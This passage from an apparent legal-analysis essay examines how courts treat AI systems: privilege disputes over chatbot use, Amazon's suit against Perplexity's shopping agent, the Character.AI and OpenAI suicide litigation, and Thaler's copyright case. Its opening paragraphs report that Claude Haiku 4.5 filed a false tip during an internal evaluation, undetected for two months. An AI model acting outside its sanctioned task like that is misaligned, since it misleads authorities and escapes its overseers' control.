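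An Anthropic employee who knowingly did this could have lost their job and faced prosecution, and colleagues would have noticed. Haiku 4.5 can't be dismissed or prosecuted. Anthropic instead suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as a company would respond to faulty equipment. In one way this works better than discipline, because the restriction covers every instance at once, while a dismissed employee can repeat the offence elsewhere. But no instance has a career to protect, so this approach relies entirely on the company finding out and choosing to act.

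An employer has to pay for a worker's wrongs partly because it controls the work and profits from it, and those reasons apply to Anthropic as much as to the removal firm. But Claude, unlike a worker, has no liability of its own, which is a reason to expect more care from the company. An employee who had filed the tip might have admitted it the next morning, or a colleague might have reported it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that police called "unacceptable".

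## Assistants as tools or as other people: two privilege rulings and Amazon v. Perplexity

Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software worked for companies. People also use AI for themselves, to prepare for a lawsuit or to shop, and then it can matter whether the AI counts as a tool or as another person. Typing a secret into a word processor doesn't share it with anyone, but telling a friend does. A shopkeeper who admits a customer carrying a calculator may still turn away an assistant the customer sends. In 2026 US courts had to decide how to treat AI assistants, first in disputes over legal privilege and then in a dispute over Amazon's website.

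### Keeping preparations for a lawsuit private

Attorney-client privilege lets clients refuse to reveal what they and their lawyers told each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. It exists because a lawyer can't advise a client well if the client is afraid to tell the truth. A client who shares these communications with an outsider usually loses the privilege. If a woman suing her employer repeats her lawyer's advice to her sister, she is no longer treating it as a secret, and a court has little reason to keep it from the other side.

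Work-product protection covers material that one side prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness, so that the other side cannot copy its preparation. Showing the notes to a sister does not defeat that purpose. The protection usually survives unless the notes go to the opponent or someone likely to pass them on.

### Heppner and Warner

On 10 February 2026 two federal judges ruled on whether an opponent could see a litigant's conversations with a chatbot. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) sided with the prosecutors in *United States v. Heppner*. They had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive of several companies, with defrauding one company's investors of more than $150 million. Before his arrest, when he knew he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these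 exchanges. His lawyers said he had written the documents in order to talk to counsel, but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough on its own to defeat the claim.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained Claude on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
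3. Heppner did not use Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff thought this was a closer question, but Claude tells users that it isn't a lawyer.

Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using a cloud-based word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. Every recognised privilege, he wrote, requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Claude's lack of such accountability therefore weighed against the user's claim of privilege.

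Rakoff also held that the reports were not work product. He read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had prepared the reports without any lawyer asking for them. Heppner's lawyers admitted that the reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect it.

In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer, Gilbarco, after her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes Warner's answer that the company could not obtain her thoughts through discovery because "that's my thought process", and that she used ChatGPT only to help draft text.

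In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, magistrate judge Anthony Patti (2026) refused the demand. Gilbarco had filed it 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence, which was enough to refuse it, but he gave further reasons. A federal rule for civil cases generally protects documents that "another party or its representative" prepares for a lawsuit, and Warner was a party. She had not forfeited that protection by using ChatGPT, because only disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, would do that. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in ...". He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

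Patti protected the company's preparations too. In the same order he refused to give Warner two reports by Gilbarco's internal investigators.

### Would a different description have changed either result?

In the two rulings, Rakoff and Patti seem to disagree about what a chatbot is, since Rakoff treats Claude as an outsider and Patti treats ChatGPT as a tool. One way to test this is to change only the description of the chatbot.

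| Claim | If the AI is like another person | If the AI is like a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Heppner, attorney-client privilege | Lost, because he told someone who is not a lawyer | Possibly kept, if the reports count as private notes for his lawyers |
| Heppner, work product under Rakoff's rule | Lost, because no lawyer asked for the reports | Lost, for the same reason |
| Warner, work product under Patti's rule | Kept, because ChatGPT is not her opponent | Kept |

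Warner would have won even if a human friend had helped with her drafts instead of ChatGPT, so Patti did not need to call ChatGPT a tool. Heppner would have lost his work-product claim even if he had written the reports himself, without AI.

The description could have mattered only to Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege. Notes that a client writes privately to show a lawyer can be privileged. Rakoff treated Heppner's case differently because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes "with a third-party, Claude". Calling Claude a third party seems odd, since Rakoff also wrote in the opinion that no human relationship with it is possible. The phrase makes more sense if the third party is Anthropic, whose policy let it keep, use and disclose what Heppner typed.

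Even that reason is open to question. Courts don't generally treat lawyers and clients as giving up privilege when they email each other through companies that keep copies of the messages. Rakoff also quoted a January 2026 order in the OpenAI copyright litigation, which held that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a chatbot company that keeps them. That reasoning resembles the old cases on bank records, which the Supreme Court refused to extend to phone location data in *Carpenter*. And FBI agents found Heppner's reports among the things they seized from his home, rather than getting them from Anthropic.

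Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) argues that *Warner* came out differently because the doctrine was different, which is mostly right. Patti never considered attorney-client privilege. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so even Rakoff might have protected her drafts. Heppner would have had a better chance on work product in Patti's court, but he could still have lost, because his opponent was the government and Anthropic's policy allowed the company to give his data to government authorities.

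The judges seem to disagree about whose preparation the law should protect. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's work-product ruling surprising. The appeals court decisions he cited, which stress lawyers' mental processes, support his reading. But Patti's reading fits the words of the civil rule better, and it also works for people who can't afford a lawyer. If the rule protected only lawyers' thoughts, a woman suing her employer without a lawyer could not see its lawyers' notes, but they could read all of hers.

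### Later rulings on chatbots and privilege

In June 2026 a Texas court considered a case that shared facts with both earlier cases. Kris Tate, a car business executive who was not a lawyer, had discussed a lawsuit with ChatGPT, and the business sought to keep the conversations from its opponents. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and held that conversations prepared in anticipation of litigation were work product under the Texas rule, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*.

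ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* attributes the result to the word "party" in the Texas rule and warns lawyers not to rely on the case elsewhere. That warning may be too cautious, since the federal civil rule that Patti quoted also protects documents prepared by a party. The case supports the view that the wording of the rule matters more than how the chatbot is described, because Tate acted much as Heppner had and won under a rule that covers what parties prepare for themselves.

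Dorfman also ordered Tate's business to identify every document from the case that it had put into ChatGPT, including confidential ones its opponents had handed over. He relied on *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal employment case in Colorado in which the court protected a litigant's AI-assisted analysis but made him name any AI platform he had used for confidential information. Jones Walker explains that the court also barred putting confidential material into consumer AI tools unless a contract forbids the provider from training on it or disclosing it.

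This approach seems better than arguing over whether a chatbot is a tool. An opponent who hands over payroll records needs to know whether the chatbot's provider will keep them, and a judge can find that out by reading the contract. Under this condition, litigants' own thoughts stay private, but they may not risk other people's secrets to get a chatbot's help.

State courts have mostly followed this line on waiver. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*, which discusses the New York case *Assini v. Hayward*, reasons that putting an analysis through an AI tool doesn't disclose it to an opponent any more than typing a draft and backing it up to cloud storage does. The comparison is fair for work product but weaker for attorney-client privilege, which disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy.

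Rakoff left open the possibility that privilege could cover a client's use of AI at a lawyer's direction. Under an older line of cases, privilege can extend to an expert whom a lawyer brings in to help with legal advice, such as an accountant who explains a client's books. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like such a professional. Here, comparing AI to a person would help the client. But the accountant's help stays secret because the accountant does not disclose it. A lawyer's instruction to use a consumer chatbot would not change its privacy policy, so a court would presumably still ask what the provider may do with the conversation.

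### Comet goes shopping

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks on websites. If a user asks it to buy a kettle on Amazon, it works roughly like this:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
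3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and the steps repeat until the kettle is in the basket.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this, and objected again afterwards. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that the agent concealed its identity and that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Browsers normally identify themselves to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet's did not show that an agent was at work, so Amazon could not easily block the agent.

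Perplexity replied in a blog post on 4 November that software is becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent", and accused Amazon of trying to stop customers from using their own assistants. It also said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In Perplexity's view, an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*).

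Amazon instead compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and travel agencies, which it described as dealing openly with restaurants and airlines. It said a shopping agent should likewise identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Amazon then sued, arguing in its complaint that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

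Neither comparison settles much. A personal shopper doesn't tell the supermarket that she's shopping for someone else, and most supermarkets wouldn't care. But she has to leave if the manager asks, even if her client is welcome there. Amazon's example is also less natural than it sounds, because some delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking them, and California passed a law in 2020 to require an agreement. Amazon also launched its own shopping agents in 2025, which gives it a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out.

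### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and it lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the site and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. A week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals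 court for the western states, put the order on hold, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports.

Chesney's view had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures gathered users' contacts from several social networks and, with their permission, sent messages through their Facebook accounts. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit compared a user's consent to letting a friend log on to an email account, but it held that consent was not enough once Facebook had refused. As an illustration, it said a bank could ban a man who turned up with a shotgun, even if a friend had lent him the key to a safe deposit box there.

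Power Ventures shows the risk of defending an agent by comparing it to a human assistant, because a human assistant is a separate visitor whom the owner of the premises can exclude. In court, Perplexity therefore argued something closer to the opposite of its blog post. It said the Assistant is "mere computer software" with no intent apart from what the user directs, much like Apple's Safari browser when it fills in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had elsewhere said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Workday likewise described its software differently to customers than it did once it faced a lawsuit.

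The appeals judges heard both sides in June. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, and Perplexity as then entering Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the court set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the three judges. His reasoning ran as follows:

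1. The act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot itself break the act.
2. Perplexity could still be liable if it used the Assistant to get into Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering the system itself.
3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer does, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
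4. The act is mainly a criminal law, and judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might even make customers guilty of helping with a crime.

Calling the Assistant a tool did little to settle the issue here, because a court must still determine who was using the tool, as it would with a crowbar. The third step resolved this by tracing which computer connected to which.

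Strangely, this makes the browser's location matter. Suppose a rival company runs the same kind of agent with the browser on its own server, and the customer types "buy me a kettle" into a phone. The customer would notice little difference and Amazon would have the same complaints, but the company's machine would now connect directly to Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) accordingly advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. The browser's location seems a poor measure of harm to a website, but it is a reasonable test under a criminal law about breaking into computers.

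Smith limited the ruling. He did not decide what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

### Amazon turns to its terms of use

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

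Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that the Assistant works differently from the description the judges relied on, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity.

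Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

Contract law avoids most of the argument about analogies. If customers have promised not to use unauthorised agents, they break that promise whether the agent is more like a secretary or a tool. But customers rarely read such terms, and Amazon's strongest sanction against them would be to close their accounts. A blind customer who relies on software to get through a checkout could reasonably object to a ban on automated help. A court enforcing the promise would need to consider how broad it was and whether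 Amazon applied it equally to its own agents.

### Who keeps the records, and who gives the orders

Describing an assistant as a tool or as another person leaves out the company behind it. Unlike a hand tool, Comet sends its maker, Perplexity, screenshots of pages from the user's account. Patti dismissed the company as "administrators somewhere in the background". Ignoring the company did no harm in Warner's case, because nothing suggested that OpenAI would pass her drafts to Gilbarco, but it would be a mistake with a provider that sold its records.

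Comparing the software to a human assistant obscures the company's role in another way. A human secretary works for one employer, remembers some of what she sees and may be loyal enough to keep quiet about it. A single company is behind every copy of a chatbot and can keep millions of conversations word for word. A judge assessing trustworthiness would therefore need to consider the company rather than Claude.

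Three kinds of fact would help a judge in both sorts of dispute.

| Fact | Is a conversation with an AI private? | May an agent enter a website? |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Does the provider keep the conversation, and could the opponent get it? | Do pages from the customer's account reach the agent's maker? |
| Terms of use | May the provider train on the conversation or disclose it? | Did the customer agree not to use agents, and did the site tell the agent's maker to stay away? |
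| Control | Did a lawyer ask for the work, or did the client do it alone? | Does the user or the company choose each step, and whose computer connects to the site? |

These facts can point in different directions. A user might lose an attorney-client privilege claim because no lawyer took part, even if the provider deletes every conversation within an hour. How much weight a judge should give each fact depends on the purpose of the rule. Retention is central to a rule about secrets, but who got in matters more under a law against breaking into computers.

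Control is the hardest to establish, because the user and the company share it. The user decides to buy a kettle, while Perplexity's servers determine where to click and, if the request is vague, which kettle to choose. Perplexity can also change how the Assistant makes these choices for all users at once. Amazon told the court that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method. The judges considered this weak evidence of harm to Amazon, but it could matter a lot to customers. If an update made the Assistant favour sellers who paid Perplexity, every user who asked for a kettle could get worse advice. An employee who took secret commissions from a shop would be cheating the employer, whereas Comet's users would have to rely on Perplexity's terms of use and on consumer law, and they might never find out about the payments.

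## Chatbots as products or as speakers: Garcia v. Character Technologies

People talk to chatbots about loneliness and despair, and families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. A court would ask what a friend who wrote such messages knew and intended, but if a machine had injured someone, it would ask whether the manufacturer had designed it safely. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case, the two sides disagreed about which comparison fits a chatbot.

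### A mother's claims

Character.AI is an app where users exchange messages with chatbots called Characters, many of which play fictional people. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to Characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on the app, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the Characters.

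Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. She said that the app was defective, that nobody had warned parents about it, and that it misled users because Characters insisted they were real people. The defendants mainly replied that the Characters' words were speech. The First Amendment limits when courts may award damages for speech.

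In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims continue (*Order*, 2025). She had to assume that the allegations were true, so she decided only whether the case could go on.

### Why the judge would not yet call the output speech

Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law barred from buying beer, and she thought the company was in a similar position. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech.

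Character Technologies argued mostly by analogy, comparing the Characters to characters in video games and to people on social media. Conway answered that resemblance alone was not enough and that it mattered how Character.AI resembled those media. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and social media companies' choices about which posts to carry because those choices are expressive. The company had not explained why either reason applied to words that a language model strings together. In Sunstein's terms, it had pointed out shared characteristics without identifying the principle that made them relevant.

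Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts that support a particular view, the program carries out their choice. If they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines which posts are hateful, it is less clear that anyone has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI was closer to the second case, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage".

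Conway did not rule that the output was not speech, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, draws attention to her qualifier. Her reasoning has a gap, because Barrett was discussing a platform's own right to express itself, while Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to listen. Someone who finds an unsigned pamphlet on a bus has an interest in reading it, whoever chose the words. If that interest is enough, the lack of a human author doesn't settle the question. Conway's better point was that the company had to show what the output expresses and had barely tried.

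### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective products even if it took reasonable care. US courts have generally refused to extend this to ideas, such as the text of *Dungeons & Dragons* books or the violent ideas in a video game. But the thing that delivers the ideas can be a product. A Florida trial court allowed a product liability claim by someone a Lyft driver had hit, because the claim alleged that the app's design distracted the driver.

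Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned what the Characters said, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design choices:

- The app did not check users' ages.
- It had no proper way to report a problem.
- Users could not shut out indecent content.
- The company had given Characters human mannerisms, such as hesitating with "Uhm".

The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

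This line is easy to apply to age checks, because an app can check ages regardless of what its chatbots say. It is harder to apply to mannerisms, because the "Uhm" is part of the text. Unlike a book's binding, which is separate from its words, a chatbot's training shapes every sentence it writes. A lawyer could therefore redescribe any harmful sentence as a defect in training, and the exception for ideas would disappear. One way to keep the line is to ask whether the proposed repair would work without anyone judging the ideas in a conversation. A time limit or a regular reminder that no human is typing would pass this test, but a ban on discussing death would not.

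Conway also let the negligence claim continue because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control, even though it did not have custody of Sewell as a hospital does of a patient. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress, because their conduct was not directed at her and she was not present.

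### The settlement and the suits against OpenAI

The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the agreement was part of a wider settlement with other families, and that Garcia ended her case on 15 October without the terms appearing on the docket. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and her view of speech was never tested against evidence.

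The next disputes mostly involve OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT had become his confidant, and that OpenAI could automatically block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to stop conversations about self-harm in the same way.

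OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The number of warnings could help either side. It shows that the safeguard detected the danger, but a jury might wonder why the conversation continued after dozens of warnings.

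OpenAI also says in its filings that ChatGPT is a software-based service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would remove this defence by applying product liability to AI systems.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April a federal judge ruled that a related suit over a murder-suicide could proceed alongside a similar state case, but did not decide who was responsible.

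State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can sue over false advertising without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

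### What each comparison requires a family to prove

| Comparison | What the claimant has to show | Evidence for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human speaker | The speaker intended harm, or knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Full transcripts, but little that shows intent; company documents can show what its staff knew |
| Product | The design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate, and this caused the injury | Tests of the same model with and without a safeguard |
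| Professional | The adviser fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession | Transcripts that experts can assess, but no licence and no settled standard for software |

In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to end his life. The case depended on what she knew about the danger he was in, which her messages to a friend helped to show. A family suing over a chatbot has a complete record of what the program wrote, but the program has no motive that a court could establish from that record. Ayres and Balkin want to close this gap with objective standards.

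The family can instead ask what the company knew. Unlike a friend who has read an alarming message, a company whose software handles millions of conversations may have no employee who has seen it. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts may have to decide whether a company "knows" what its automated systems have flagged. In Raine, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had comprehensive documentation of the conversations' themes.

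Claims that require proof of fault have been hard to win. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a federal lawsuit. *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or knew the statement was false.

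A product claim avoids questions about motive. Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Product claimants often also try to show that a safer design was available, which is easier to test because a model can be copied. Nobody can rerun a human conversation, but an expert with the original weights could continue the same chat 1,000 times with a safeguard and 1,000 times without it. If the model gave a dangerous answer 400 times without the safeguard and 20 times with it, that would be good evidence of a defect. This test works only if the company has kept the original weights, so a judge may need to order the company to preserve them early in the case.

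Such a test would not prove causation. Even if a design is defective, the person may have died anyway, as OpenAI argues Raine would have. Families will need evidence about the person's life as well as about the software.

### Licensed therapists and the Illinois ban

Sewell also exchanged messages with a Character described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy). A human therapist must meet professional standards, and one who ignored signs that a patient was at risk could face a malpractice suit and lose their licence, but no licensing board could discipline the Character. Conway let the deceptive practices claim continue on the basis that Sewell believed the Characters were real. She noted that Garcia never specifically alleged he thought the therapist was licensed.

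Illinois took a more direct approach in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks that they review. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

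The department therefore has to prove only that a company offered therapy without a licensed therapist, not that the chatbot's advice was bad or hurt anyone. This is easy when a company markets its product as a therapist and much harder with a general chatbot. Someone who writes to ChatGPT about panic attacks may be using it as a therapist, although OpenAI doesn't sell it as one. The act exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, and it isn't obvious whether that exemption covers such a conversation.

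In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

States license therapists partly because patients can't easily judge who is competent, and that reason applies fully to chatbots. A licence is also an indirect check on training that nobody can inspect. This second reason is weaker for chatbots, because a regulator could test one on thousands of sample conversations before approving it, which is impossible with a person. Illinois's ban doesn't allow for such approval. The ban makes most sense if people who would have used a chatbot see a therapist instead, but many would see nobody.

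### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. The EU has thus settled by legislation a point that OpenAI disputes in California. The revised directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Courts may have to decide when an update to a chatbot makes it a new product.

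Under the directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can succeed by showing that a defect or causal link is likely, unless the company proves otherwise.

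The directive's preamble keeps a version of Conway's line by saying that information is not a product. An earlier ruling by the EU Court of Justice, from 2021, shows what this could mean. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

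If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would argue that the advice was information, and the user would answer that software which gives dangerous medical advice is unsafe. The user's argument seems stronger when the chatbot gives such advice repeatedly, since that is a fault in how the system works, than when it makes a single error that any reference book might contain.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national rules that require fault. In some cases judges could have presumed that a company's fault caused its AI system's output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for harms the product directive doesn't cover, such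 as when biased software rejects a job applicant or a chatbot damages the reputation of someone like Holmen.

### The readers' interest in receiving speech

Critics of the *Garcia* order worry about how it will affect other chatbot users. Character Technologies' motion, quoted in AEI's *free speech or culpable conduct*, relied on a long line of cases in which courts dismissed claims that harmful speech had led to a suicide or a killing. If a publisher had to pay whenever a vulnerable reader came to harm, it would print only what was safe for the most vulnerable. Adults would lose novels about suicide and frank books about depression, including books that help people.

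*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech organisation FIRE, applies this concern to AI, which it describes as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information. Developers facing large damages might make chatbots refuse to discuss grief, war or *Romeo and Juliet*. A ruling that chatbot output is not speech would also make it easier for a government to dictate what chatbots may say about politics. This last risk seems the most serious, because it doesn't depend on how companies react to lawsuits.

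A suit filed in October 2026 shows why the concern is reasonable. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says the chatbot led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. Any good library has books of pessimistic philosophy, and a court that treated the ideas as a defect would be restricting what other people may read. But the family also says the safeguards were too weak for a developing mind. A court could consider how OpenAI treats 15-year-old users without deciding whether the philosophy was sound.

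The reply to the critics is that a chatbot, unlike a book, answers one reader in private, adapts to what that reader has just said, and can go on for months. Its maker can also build software that looks for signs that a particular user is in danger, which a novelist can't do. Requiring the maker to use such software reasonably is different from punishing the maker for an idea. Courts could accept that users have a right to receive a chatbot's output and still allow claims about age checks or Characters that pretend to be human. Conway's ruling on products didn't depend on her doubts about whether chatbot output is speech.

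The reply is less complete for safeguards that read the conversation, because they react to its content and make mistakes. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a real crisis, and a detector catches 95 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 crises and flag about 100,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. If the chatbot responds to each flag by showing a helpline number, about 100,000 people see a message they didn't need. If it ends the conversation, they lose access to lawful speech, and they might include a novelist or a grieving widow. A company liable only for missed crises would have a strong incentive to end the conversations, so a court judging the design should also consider the harm to people the safeguard wrongly interrupts.

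## A machine as author and employee: Thaler v. Perlmutter

Judge Conway hesitated to call a chatbot's output speech partly because it was unclear that any person had chosen the words. The same uncertainty affects ownership, because copyright normally begins with the person who wrote the text or painted the picture, and the right to a patent begins with the person who devised the invention. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has asked courts in several countries how these rules apply when a machine did the work. He has compared his machines to an author and an employee, and has claimed to own their inventions much as a farmer owns a newborn lamb. Courts in Washington and London rejected all of these arguments.

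### A picture with no human author

In 2019 Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had made the picture autonomously. According to Sterne Kessler's *Is Copyright Paradise Lost for A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, he asked to register the picture "as a work-for-hire to the owner of the Creativity Machine".

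A work made for hire is typically something an employee creates as part of the job. US law treats the employer as its author, so a film studio owns drawings from the moment its animators make them. Thaler argued that companies count as authors under this rule even though they aren't human either.

The Office refused because no human being had created the picture. Its review board added that Thaler and the machine had no contract. A trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 March 2025.

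### Why the appeals court required a human

The US Copyright Act does not define "author". In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett worked out the meaning from what the act assumes about authors:

- They can own property, because copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists.
- They live and die, because copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
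- They may leave a widow, widower, children or grandchildren, who inherit certain rights.
- They can sign a document, which they must do to transfer a copyright.
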